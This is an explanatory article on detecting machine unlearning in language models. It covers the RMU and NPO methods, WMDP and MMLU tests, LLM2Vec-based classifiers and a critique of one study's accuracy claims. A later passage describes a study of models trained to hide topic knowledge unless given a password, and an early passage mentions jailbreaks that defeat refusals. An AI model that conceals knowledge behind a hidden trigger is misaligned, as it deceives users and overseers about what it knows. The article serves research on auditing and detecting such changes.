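# Detecting from its outputs whether a language model has undergone unlearning

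## What is unlearning, and what would it mean to detect it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, that knowledge might be one person's private details, the text of a novel, or a whole subject such as the engineering of viruses. Research on unlearning has mostly asked whether the knowledge is really removed and whether the rest of the model still works. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) asked whether an outsider can tell from a model's outputs that it has undergone unlearning. They tested four open models and two unlearning methods, and found that a simple classifier often can. Their study, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, supplies most of the direct evidence on the question, so its definitions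 and methods matter a good deal.

### Why developers remove knowledge, and how

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them, including social security numbers, while laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives privacy as one reason for unlearning, along with copyright, because a model may recite a memorised book, and danger, because a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work may help someone build a biological weapon. The usual safeguard for dangerous subjects is to train the model to refuse. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts crafted to defeat the safeguard, and argues that a jailbroken model can reveal little if it lacks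 the dangerous knowledge.

The cleanest way to unlearn is to delete the unwanted data, called the forget set, and train a new model on the rest. The remaining data is the retain set, on which the model should keep performing well. The new model has never seen the forget set. Researchers call this exact unlearning and treat it as the gold standard, but retraining a large language model for every deletion costs far too much. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the weights of the already trained model, called the original model, with a short period of further training. For one of their two methods, Chen and colleagues ran only 140 steps of four examples each.

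*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies disagree about what the result of unlearning should look like. Some check whether the model still gives out the memorised information. Others require its outputs to resemble those of a hypothetical retrained model, which could mean giving one specific wrong answer.

This disagreement matters for detection. A retrained model would do worse than the original on questions about the removed topic, so a classifier comparing their answers might separate the two even if the unlearning were perfect, just by detecting that the retrained model doesn't know the topic. Current methods seem to leave other signs too. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model that never learned the facts in question, and finds that the unlearned models give the correct answer a far lower probability than that model does.

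### One objective, two forget losses

Approximate methods mostly fit a common template, which Chen and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) \;+\; \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets more of the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model performs worse on the retain set or drifts from its old behaviour there. The weight γ ≥ 0 sets how much forgetting the developer will trade for keeping the rest intact. Without the retain loss, a model could achieve a low forget loss by answering "I don't know" to everything.

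Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The two in the main study come from different families.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, works on the inside of the model. As text passes through, each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. RMU spoils those vectors for text from the forget set:

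$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{v} \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state of a text x at one chosen middle layer. The developer draws the vector **v** at random once and then keeps it fixed, and the constant c scales it. The expression $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between the hidden state and the scaled vector, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the forget set. Minimising the loss therefore moves the hidden state of every forget-set text towards the same arbitrary point, whatever the text is about, which makes it hard for later layers to use. The retain loss is the squared distance between the updated model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original, measured on harmless text.

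An earlier version of RMU steered the hidden states in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered. The effect came from making the vectors much larger, so a random direction worked just as well. RMU also changes only a few layers. In the main study, it changes layers 5 to 7 of the smallest model, Zephyr-7B, and layers 13 to 15 of the largest, Yi-34B.

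Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, works on the output probabilities instead. Its ancestor, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. NPO drops the preferred half of the pair and treats each forget-set response as rejected:

$$\ell_f^{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

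The prompt is x and the response to forget is y. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to y, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen original gives it. (The main study writes the same loss with a logistic function and uses a single x for the prompt and response together.) At the start the two models are identical, so the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is 1 and the loss is (2/β) log 2. As training lowers the probability of y, the ratio and the loss both fall towards zero.

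The positive constant β controls how quickly the updates weaken. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where r is the ratio. This factor equals 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the response becomes improbable. Chen and colleagues call β a temperature, while Zhang and colleagues call it an *inverse* temperature. The second name better fits Zhang and colleagues' result that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero, the high-temperature limit. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Its loss has no lower bound, so the model can keep changing until it produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse, and they designed NPO to slow it down.

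Neither RMU's nor NPO's forget loss specifies a replacement answer. RMU's does not depend on the model's output, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO's needs no instruction about what the model should answer instead. Whatever the model writes in place of the forgotten response is a by-product of the edit, so these responses are a natural place for a classifier to look for a regular difference between the original and the unlearned model. Such a difference is called an "unlearning trace".

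### WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something needs to choose a topic and have questions to test the result. The main study takes its topic from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that academics and technical consultants wrote for Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions test knowledge close to dangerous capabilities, but its developers removed anything they judged sensitive. A model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks much of what a malicious user would want. After unlearning with RMU, Yi-34B's score on the biosecurity questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Guessing would give 25%.

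MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, measures the knowledge that unlearning should leave intact. Yi-34B's score fell from 72.6% to 70.6% after RMU, so the model kept most of its general knowledge. UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, supplies open-ended chat questions. For trace detection, the scores matter less than the text the models write. Chen and colleagues remove the answer choices from WMDP questions so that the model responds freely. They keep the choices for MMLU, because these carry much of the question's meaning, and ask for some analysis before the final answer.

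WMDP prompts count as forget-relevant, and MMLU and UltraChat prompts as forget-irrelevant. Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with the removed topics, but some do, because the benchmark includes virology and computer security. Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security.

Chen and colleagues describe the forget set as 3,668 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, but that figure also includes chemistry. By the benchmark's own count, the two subjects have 3,260 questions. In the original RMU recipe, the questions are used only for testing. The forget set consists of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set is Wikitext, a general text corpus with no particular link to the forgotten subjects.

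Chen and colleagues used the WMDP benchmark because it covers knowledge that models already have, so they could start from standard chat models and attribute any change to the unlearning. TOFU, a common alternative, consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, which a researcher must fine-tune into a model before removing some of them. That extra training can damage the model and leave marks of its own. However, with TOFU it takes little compute to train a comparison model on only the authors to be kept, which shows how a model behaves when it never learned the removed material. Retraining Yi-34B without its biology knowledge for the same purpose is impractical, and the study compares the unlearned model only with the original.

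### Three different things to find out

Chen and colleagues use the term *unlearning trace detection* for determining whether a model has undergone unlearning. The answer applies to the model as a whole, so a correct "yes" does not identify which topic the developer removed or which documents were in the forget set.

Working out *what* the developer removed is a separate task. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) discusses a version called deletion reconstruction, where the attacker tries to recover information about the deleted example, such as its label. For a language model, that could mean recovering the forgotten prompts.

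Another question is whether a particular item was in the forget set. The same survey calls this deletion inference. The attacker has a deleted record and one that the developer left in place, and must tell which is which. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson, 2025) tests for this in language models by slightly altering a passage and measuring how the model's prediction loss changes. It reports a flatter pattern for unlearned data than for retained or unrelated data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) explicitly distinguishes its own test of a specific passage from a test of whether a model was unlearned at all.

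Detecting unlearning is also different from testing whether it worked. A method could remove the knowledge completely but leave detectable oddities in the model's writing, or it could leave the knowledge in place and change the outputs too little for a classifier to detect. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) shows that information about forgotten data can remain readable in a model's hidden states after unlearning that appears successful.

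Sometimes the signs of unlearning are obvious without a classifier. RMU-unlearned Yi-34B often answers WMDP questions with strings of disconnected words, though its answers to MMLU questions stay coherent. But an outsider who does not know what the developer removed has no particular reason to ask about it, so Chen and colleagues treat prompts unrelated to the removed content ("forget-irrelevant" prompts) as the most important case.

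### What the detector sees, and what it needs first

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, the last layer produces a vector called the pre-logit activation. A final matrix turns that vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and a sampling rule picks the next token. A detector can take its input from several points in this process.

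Someone using an ordinary chat window sees only the text. Some programming interfaces also return scores or probabilities for tokens. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker with paid access receives tokens and logits but no internal activations. To read the activations, an observer has to run the model, which anyone with suitable hardware can do once the developer has published the weights.

For trace detection, Chen and colleagues test both ends of this range, with one classifier that uses the output text and another that uses activations. They present access to activations as a worst case that strengthens a signal already present in the text. (Their abstract says "prediction logits", but the activation-based classifier takes the vector one step before the logits.) They use token probabilities only in a follow-up experiment, which tests whether an observer who already knows that the model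 is unlearned can tell if a prompt belongs to the forgotten domain.

Besides seeing the suspect model's outputs, whoever builds the classifier also needs labelled outputs from an original model and its unlearned counterpart to train it. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and apply RMU or NPO themselves, provided they have guessed the method correctly. Li and colleagues also imagine a provider who serves the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved virologists and security professionals. An approved user could then collect answers from both. If the developer has kept the original private, the attacker must train on another pair of models and hope that unlearning left a similar trace in the suspect model.

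The labelled outputs also weaken the assumption that the attacker cannot ask about the forgotten topic. Chen and colleagues train their default classifier on answers to both WMDP and MMLU questions. Their attacker therefore does not need forget-relevant prompts to question the suspect model, but has already used them to train the classifier.

### An earlier attack with both models in hand

The concern that deleting data might reveal what was deleted predates this work on language models. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one behind the main study) examined ordinary classifiers, which assign a record to a category and attach probabilities. The attacker has one record, such as a patient's file, and can query the model before and after the deletion. The attacker joins the two sets of probabilities for that record, or subtracts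 one from the other, and passes the result to a second classifier, which judges whether the record was in the original training data but not in the new training data.

This attack also needs labelled examples, which the attacker gets by training imitation models, known as shadow models, on other data and deleting known records from them. AUC measures how reliably an attack ranks true cases above false ones, with 0.5 for guessing. On a decision tree that generalised well, the attack reached an AUC of 0.89, while a standard attack that saw only the original model scored close to 0.5. Publishing only the predicted category, without probabilities, was an effective defence.

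In the basic set-up, the "unlearned" model had actually been retrained, so careless removal cannot explain the leak. The information came from comparing the two models. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) argues more generally that even a perfect deletion may harm the privacy of the deleted example if someone can query the model before and after the deletion.

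This kind of attacker could easily detect that the developer had updated the model by checking whether the stored output for a record differed from the current one. But the attacker must have queried the model before the update, and *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, objects that access to both versions is sometimes impractical. Chen, Pal and colleagues remove only part of this requirement. Their classifier can judge a response without an earlier version of the suspect model, but they trained it using a pair of models whose history was already known.

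## How is the classifier built?

Chen and colleagues ask an original model and its unlearned copy the same questions. They label each response with the model that wrote it, then train a classifier to predict the label from the text. Because both models answer every question, the topic of a response does not reveal its label, and guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers first tried a simpler measure, perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They computed it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. RMU-unlearned Yi-34B's answers to WMDP questions had low perplexity because they were repetitive or empty. On MMLU questions, the perplexities of the original and unlearned models largely overlapped. Perplexity is therefore not enough to tell the two models apart on harmless prompts, and the classifier has to learn other differences from labelled examples.

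### The training and test questions

The default training set contains two labelled responses to each of 2,900 WMDP and 2,900 MMLU questions, chosen at random, for a total of 11,600 texts. For testing, Chen and colleagues hold out 355 questions from each of WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat. That should give 710 test responses per source, and most of the reported accuracies fit this number. For example, the reported accuracy for RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B on WMDP is 90.56%, which matches 643 correct out of 710.

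The WMDP training and test questions total 3,255, just short of the benchmark's 3,260 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. If the study drew only on those two subjects, the classifier trained on about nine-tenths of the available questions about the removed topics. The WMDP and MMLU test questions are new to the classifier, but they closely resemble the training questions from the same benchmark. UltraChat is a harder test because the training set contains no chat responses.

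Each classifier also covers only one pair of models. The one for RMU-unlearned Yi-34B is trained on answers from Yi-34B and its unlearned copy, then tested on more answers from the same two models. Covering four models and two unlearning methods therefore takes eight classifiers.

### What LLM2Vec does

The classifier consists of an encoder, which turns a text into a vector, and a small network called the head, which turns that vector into a prediction. The encoder is an LLM2Vec model, which is an ordinary language model converted into a text encoder (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024, *LLM2Vec*).

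An ordinary language model works from left to right, so the vector for each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. This restriction is necessary for generating text, but it is a handicap for representing a finished text, because the early vectors contain nothing about what comes later. The conversion has three steps:

1. Remove the restriction, so that every token's vector can draw on the whole text. On its own this usually makes things worse, because the model never trained that way. Llama-3-8B's average score on a benchmark of 56 text-embedding datasets fell from 43.98 to 30.56.
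2. Hide some of the tokens and train the model to predict them from the text on both sides.
3. Pass each sentence through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. Train the model to make the two resulting vectors similar to each other and different from the vectors of other sentences.

The second and third steps use text from Wikipedia, which was presumably already in the models' training data, so these steps probably teach the model little besides how to represent text. They take less than five hours on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. The converted Mistral-7B scored 56.80 on the same benchmark. BERT, an older encoder that uses the text on both sides of each token from the start, scored 45.45 after similar training on sentence pairs made the same way.

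Chen and colleagues describe LLM2Vec as lightweight, but BehnamGhader and colleagues' versions have 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifier could therefore be as large as the smaller models whose outputs it classifies.

### From vector to prediction

LLM2Vec works best when it represents a text by the average of its token vectors. With that choice, the whole calculation is

$$\mathbf{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{e}_i, \qquad (s_{\text{original}},\, s_{\text{unlearned}}) = W_2\,\phi(W_1\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2$$

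Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the encoder's vector for the i-th of n tokens, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the average of these vectors. The head's first layer multiplies $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, adds $\mathbf{b}_1$ and applies a nonlinear function φ. The second multiplies the result by $W_2$ and adds $\mathbf{b}_2$, which gives one score for each label. The classifier predicts the label with the higher score.

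Training makes three passes over the labelled responses in batches of eight, or about 4,350 updates if it uses all 11,600 texts. The updates change the encoder as well as the head. This probably matters because LLM2Vec was originally trained to represent what a text means, and the original and unlearned models may give answers with the same meaning. Fine-tuning lets the encoder become more sensitive to wording or layout if those help to distinguish the two models' answers.

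Suppose we test both models by asking why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. The original explains that starch crystallises faster in the cold and suggests a bread bin. The unlearned model gives the same explanation in slightly different words and suggests the freezer. Both answers are fluent, and the question is unrelated to biosecurity.

The classifier labels one answer at a time. Suppose the original model and the unlearned model both answer the same question. For the original's answer, the head gives a score of 0.1 for "original" and 0.4 for "unlearned", so the classifier wrongly predicts "unlearned". For the unlearned model's answer, the scores are 0.3 and 1.2, so it correctly predicts "unlearned", with a softmax probability of about 71%. This question accounts for two of the 710 responses and one correct prediction.

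The same scores favour "unlearned" more strongly for the second answer, so they would have correctly identified which of the two answers came from the unlearned model. The study instead measures accuracy at judging each answer on its own, which is harder and closer to the task an outsider with a single suspect model would face.

Real answers can be just as hard to tell apart by eye. Chen and colleagues show how Yi-34B and its RMU-unlearned copy answered a multiple-choice question about spatial clustering algorithms. Both go through the options in a few short sentences and choose "All of the above". The unlearned copy's answer doesn't look damaged. It mostly describes what each algorithm is good for, while the original model's answer describes what each one does.

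### The encoder matters most on open-ended chat

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on RMU-unlearned Yi-34B with three older encoders in place of LLM2Vec, each with a two-layer head. The accuracies were:

| Encoder | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | 94.37% | 95.77% | 87.46% |
| BERT | 88.59% | 88.31% | 69.15% |
| GPT-2 | 88.03% | 96.06% | 62.39% |
| T5 | 85.35% | 82.96% | 59.72% |

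LLM2Vec is not always the most accurate encoder, although they conclude that it is. GPT-2 classified two more of the 710 MMLU responses correctly, and for NPO-unlearned Yi-34B, LLM2Vec's 98.87% on MMLU was the lowest of the four. Those differences are tiny, since every encoder got more than 98% on both WMDP and MMLU after NPO. On UltraChat, the NPO results ranged from 86.20% for T5 to 99.15% for LLM2Vec. LLM2Vec's clear advantage is on chat, and it is largest for RMU.

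GPT-2's perplexities for answers from the original and RMU-unlearned models largely overlapped, yet after training on labelled examples, GPT-2 could classify the answers almost perfectly on MMLU. So the answers differed in some regular way that perplexity did not reflect.

GPT-2 then lost almost 34 percentage points between MMLU and UltraChat, while LLM2Vec lost about 8. A likely reason is that MMLU answers follow a pattern of analysis and then a final choice. An encoder can do well by learning how each model fills in that pattern, for example how it introduces the final answer. Chat responses don't have to follow the pattern, so the encoder needs to have learned features of the model's writing that carry over to other kinds of text. LLM2Vec seems to do this better, perhaps because its language model had already learned from a much wider range of writing. The study doesn't test this explanation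 directly.

There is also evidence that LLM2Vec is better at picking up small differences. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already used it in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* to identify which language model wrote a text, and Chen and colleagues cite that work as a reason for choosing it. On responses from commercial chat models, LLM2Vec reached 97.1% accuracy, against 90.5% to 92.1% for BERT, T5 and GPT-2. On responses from models without chat training, which were harder to tell apart, it reached 87.3%, against 66.0% to 80.2%. The training and test prompts came from the same collection in each case, so a change in the kind of text can't explain the gap.

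Neither comparison shows which feature of LLM2Vec helps, because it differs from the older encoders in size, training data and design. On tasks such as labelling parts of speech, BehnamGhader and colleagues found that their language models beat a strong conventional encoder even before the conversion, which they attribute to the models' greater size and larger training data. The same may be true here, in which case the conversion would matter less than the underlying model.

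Low accuracy can be due to the encoder. With T5, accuracy on Yi-34B's chat responses was 59.72%, which on its own might have suggested that RMU leaves almost no trace in them. Similarly, a poor result with LLM2Vec doesn't prove that the text contains no trace, because a stronger encoder might find one.

### The training mix matters less

Chen and colleagues also varied the mix of WMDP and MMLU responses in the training set, this time for Llama-3.1-8B after RMU:

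| Test prompts | Trained on 25% WMDP, 75% MMLU | Trained on half of each | Trained on 75% WMDP, 25% MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 91.43% | 93.24% | 94.37% |
| MMLU | 81.23% | 78.87% | 79.48% |
| UltraChat | 70.54% | 67.60% | 69.32% |

Accuracy on WMDP rises a little with the share of WMDP responses in the training data, as expected. On MMLU and UltraChat, the default half-and-half mix does worst. These differences of two or three points are probably noise, since a real effect of the ratio ought to put the middle value between the other two. Leaving out one kind of response altogether matters much more. For most of the models unlearned with RMU, a classifier trained only on WMDP responses does little better than chance on other prompts.

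The amount of training data may also matter. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving up to about 10,000 responses from each model, but the default training set here has only 5,800 from each. More data might improve the weaker RMU results, though WMDP data is hard to add because the number of questions is limited.

### One random seed

Chen and colleagues use a single random seed, 42, to fix the procedure's random choices, such as which questions go into the training set, the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. This makes the experiment easier to repeat exactly, but it doesn't show how much the accuracies would change with another seed, and they report no error bars.

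Part of the uncertainty is easy to estimate. If a classifier gets a fraction p of n test responses right, and the responses are independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 710 responses, the margin of error is about 3.4 points for an accuracy of 67.60% and 2.4 points for 87.46%. These figures are approximate because the responses come in pairs that answer the same question, so they aren't fully independent. The differences between the training mixes are small enough that they could be due to chance, but LLM2Vec's 18-point lead over BERT on UltraChat is far too large for the choice of test questions to explain. A classifier that only guessed would usually score between 46.3% and 53.7%, so the 53.68% for RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B on MMLU is barely distinguishable from guessing.

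This margin accounts only for the random choice of test questions. It omits variation between training runs, which could be larger on UltraChat than elsewhere. Two runs might do equally well on MMLU by relying on different features of the text, only one of which carries over to chat. Training each encoder several times would show whether GPT-2's 62.39% is typical or unusually low.

Retraining the classifier with another seed would not change the unlearned model. RMU pushes the hidden states towards a random vector, so running it again with a different vector would produce a different unlearned copy of Yi-34B, whose responses might be easier or harder to recognise. Finding out how much of the 87.46% is due to RMU in general and how much to this copy would require repeating both the unlearning and the classifier training.

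## Can it tell from answers unrelated to the forgotten topic, and does model size matter?

The text-based classifier can detect RMU in all four models from their answers about the removed topics. On other answers, its accuracy ranges from 50%, which is chance, to almost 96%, depending on the model. The table shows the response-level accuracies Chen and colleagues report for their default classifiers, trained on equal numbers of WMDP and MMLU answers.

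| Test prompts | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 90.56% | 93.24% | 95.07% | 94.37% |
| MMLU | 53.68% | 78.87% | 76.90% | 95.77% |
| UltraChat | 50.14% | 67.60% | 65.07% | 87.46% |

Accuracies for the four models are within five percentage points of each other on WMDP, but they span 42 points on MMLU and 37 on UltraChat. The classifier for Zephyr-7B got 356 of 710 chat responses right, one more than half, so an outsider who could ask only harmless questions would learn nothing from it. For Yi-34B, the same outsider could classify most individual chat answers correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the classifiers are right on about two-thirds of chat answers, so a single answer is weak evidence, but many together might be enough.

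Accuracy is higher on MMLU than on UltraChat for every model, which is expected because the classifiers were not trained on chat answers. MMLU has far too few questions on virology and computer security to explain the 95.77% accuracy, but UltraChat is still the better test of whether unlearning can be detected from ordinary conversation.

### Why answers about the forgotten topic are easier

One WMDP question is about why enteroviruses and rhinoviruses keep circulating despite strict precautions. The original Yi-34B gives a short, sensible explanation. The RMU-unlearned copy repeats "and" and "around" over and over, with stray punctuation in between.

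GPT-2's perplexity puts a number on the difference. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that GPT-2 gives to token $w_i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Repetition lowers it, because after a few rounds of "and around" the next round is easy to predict. That is why the unlearned model's WMDP answers have such low perplexity, even though they make no sense.

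Perplexity helps to explain why WMDP answers are easy to classify, but it can't explain why Zephyr-7B's MMLU answers are so much harder than Yi-34B's. Chen and colleagues found that the perplexities of the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B largely overlap on MMLU, yet Yi-34B is the one model for which the classifier does slightly better on MMLU than on WMDP.

Another measurement covers all four models. The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is zero when the model is certain which token comes next, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. RMU raised the average entropy by 1.9 to 2.9 on WMDP prompts, but only by 0.1 to 0.5 on MMLU prompts. (This is compatible with the low perplexity. Entropy describes the model's own uncertainty after reading the prompt, and perplexity describes how predictable the finished answer is to GPT-2.)

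The small changes on MMLU don't correspond to the classifier's accuracy, though. Yi-34B's entropy rose by 0.18, less than Llama's 0.25 or Qwen's 0.46, yet its answers are by far the easiest to classify. Chen and colleagues' entropy table also warrants some caution, because it lists a non-zero divergence between each original model and itself, which is impossible under their definition.

Unlearning generally seems to have its strongest effect near the forget set. *PreUnlearn* (2026) groups test material by its distance from the forget set and compares a model's perplexity on it before and after unlearning. The average increase shrank with distance for every combination of model and method. With gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose almost thirteenfold in the nearest group. Perplexity on some of the more distant material hardly changed. If RMU behaves the same way, it changes the model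 least on material far from the forget set, which includes most chat questions.

### Does the classifier need examples about the topic?

The default classifier learns partly from WMDP answers, which an attacker who doesn't know the removed topic couldn't collect. To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues trained more classifiers, some on WMDP answers only and some on MMLU answers only:

| Model | Test prompts | Trained on WMDP only | Trained on MMLU only | Trained on both |
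|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | 97.20% | 50.00% | 90.56% |
| | MMLU | 51.55% | 52.67% | 53.68% |
| | UltraChat | 51.83% | 50.83% | 50.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP | 95.49% | 68.45% | 93.24% |
| | MMLU | 51.83% | 79.72% | 78.87% |
| | UltraChat | 55.21% | 69.30% | 67.60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP | 94.93% | 73.66% | 95.07% |
| | MMLU | 54.08% | 76.06% | 76.90% |
| | UltraChat | 56.62% | 64.37% | 65.07% |
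| Yi-34B | WMDP | 91.69% | 68.73% | 94.37% |
| | MMLU | 61.41% | 98.87% | 95.77% |
| | UltraChat | 58.72% | 84.42% | 87.46% |

A classifier trained only on WMDP answers works well on WMDP and badly on everything else. It probably learns to associate unlearning with broken text, so it would mistake the unlearned model's mostly fluent answers to MMLU questions for the original's. Yi-34B is a partial exception, at 61.41% on MMLU, so at least some of what the classifier learned from the broken answers also appears in the fluent ones. Chen and colleagues write that leaving out MMLU answers improves accuracy on WMDP for nearly all models, but their figures show a clear gain for Zephyr-7B, a smaller one for Llama, a tie for Qwen, and a loss for Yi-34B.

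They are more negative about training on MMLU answers alone, which they say "fails to enable effective trace detection". That is true for Zephyr-7B, where nothing works on unrelated prompts, and largely true on WMDP prompts, which an attacker who doesn't know the topic won't be using. On unrelated prompts, MMLU-only training does about as well as the mix. For Llama it gives 79.72% on MMLU against 78.87% for the mix, a difference of six responses out of 710, and it is also slightly ahead on UltraChat. For Qwen it is slightly behind on both, and for Yi-34B it is three points ahead on MMLU and three behind on UltraChat.

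The classifiers train on different amounts of data, which complicates the comparison. The MMLU-only classifiers learn from answers to 5,800 MMLU questions, twice as many as the mixed classifiers get, and the WMDP-only classifiers learn from answers to 2,900 questions. WMDP answers may therefore still help with unrelated prompts, and the extra MMLU answers may make up for their absence. This hardly matters for an attacker, because general exam questions are plentiful and anyone who can't write questions about the removed topic can collect more general ones.

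The MMLU-only classifiers do surprisingly badly on WMDP. The one for Yi-34B labels almost 99% of MMLU answers correctly but only 68.73% of WMDP answers, even though a human reader would often see the difference in the WMDP answers at a glance. Its training data presumably contained no strings of disconnected words, so it could not learn to associate them with unlearning. The Zephyr-7B classifier's accuracy on WMDP is exactly 50.00%, which is what a classifier would get by giving every answer the same label.

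None of these experiments varies the forgotten topic. All four models unlearned WMDP material, so even the MMLU-only classifiers were trained and tested on models with the same knowledge removed. Attackers who train a classifier on their own unlearned copy must choose a topic for that copy to forget. If they choose the wrong one, the classifier works only if unlearning leaves a similar trace regardless of topic.

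A related experiment suggests that some traces carry over to unrelated answers. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) studied models that hide what they know about a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user supplies a password. They trained the models with methods from unlearning research, including gradient ascent and direct preference optimization, then asked them for short stories unrelated to the hidden topic. A classifier trained only on stories from other models hiding other topics still told the altered models from the originals with more than 95% accuracy.

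Ashok and colleagues used methods other than RMU, and these seem to have changed the models' writing more than RMU did. The resulting models wrote more repetitive stories than models told in the prompt to hide a topic, with an average of 228 different three-word sequences against 314. Ten computer science graduate students who had studied labelled examples identified 70% of the samples correctly when the model had learned to hide its knowledge through direct preference optimization.

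Ashok and colleagues question whether unlearned models are easy to identify mainly because unlearning damages their writing. This explanation fits their own results and the WMDP answers, but it fits the MMLU answers of RMU-unlearned Yi-34B less well. That model lost less than two points on MMLU and its answers have normal perplexity, yet the classifier labels at least 95% of them correctly, whether or not it has seen WMDP answers. The classifier is therefore detecting something other than a general collapse in fluency.

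### The claim of over 90% accuracy

In the abstract of the conference version, Chen and colleagues write that unlearning traces can be detected "with over 90% accuracy even under forget-irrelevant inputs", a stronger claim than their table supports. For RMU, accuracy from text alone exceeds 90% in only one of the eight pairings of model and unrelated prompt source, Yi-34B on MMLU. Across the four models, accuracy averages about 76% on MMLU and 68% on UltraChat.

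The claim holds after NPO, where accuracy on unrelated prompts is above 98% for every model. It also holds for RMU when the classifier uses activations, with accuracy above 90% even on Zephyr-7B's MMLU answers. A reader of the abstract could easily miss that the claimed accuracy depends on the unlearning method or on access to the model's internals, especially given its emphasis that text alone can be enough.

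The preprint's abstract is closer to the results for text. In it, Chen and colleagues claim over 90% for forget-relevant prompts, but for unrelated prompts they claim only that detectability remains high in large models. On their conference slides, they also say that the traces in unrelated answers show up especially in the activations.

### Are larger models easier to detect?

The conference abstract also claims that larger models are more detectable. Yi-34B, the largest of the four, is the easiest to detect on unrelated prompts. It is 17 points ahead of the next model on MMLU and 20 points ahead on UltraChat, far more than the choice of test questions could explain. Zephyr-7B, the smallest, is the hardest to detect. A separate experiment, in which a single classifier had to identify both the model and whether it was unlearned, gave similar results. On MMLU answers, the classifier mostly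 confused Zephyr-7B with its unlearned copy, while accuracy for both versions of Yi-34B stayed high.

The mid-sized models fit the trend less well. Llama-3.1-8B has only about a billion more parameters than Zephyr-7B, but detection accuracy on MMLU is 25 points higher for Llama. Qwen2.5-14B is almost twice the size of Llama, but its detection accuracy is about two points lower on both MMLU and UltraChat. That difference could be noise, but there is no sign of an increase.

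Four models are very few for finding a trend. Of their 24 possible orders, one matches the order of size exactly, and three, including the observed one, differ from it by a single swap between neighbours. If size had no effect, an order at least this close to size would still turn up one time in six. UltraChat gives the same order as MMLU, but it adds little independent support because the answers come from the same eight models.

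The models also come from four different families, so they differ in training data, design and chat training as well as size. They didn't undergo the same RMU procedure either. In the table, c is the factor that scales RMU's random target vector, and γ is the weight on keeping other behaviour intact:

| Model | c | γ | Layers changed | MMLU score before and after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.5 | 1,200 | 5–7 | 58.49% → 57.45% |
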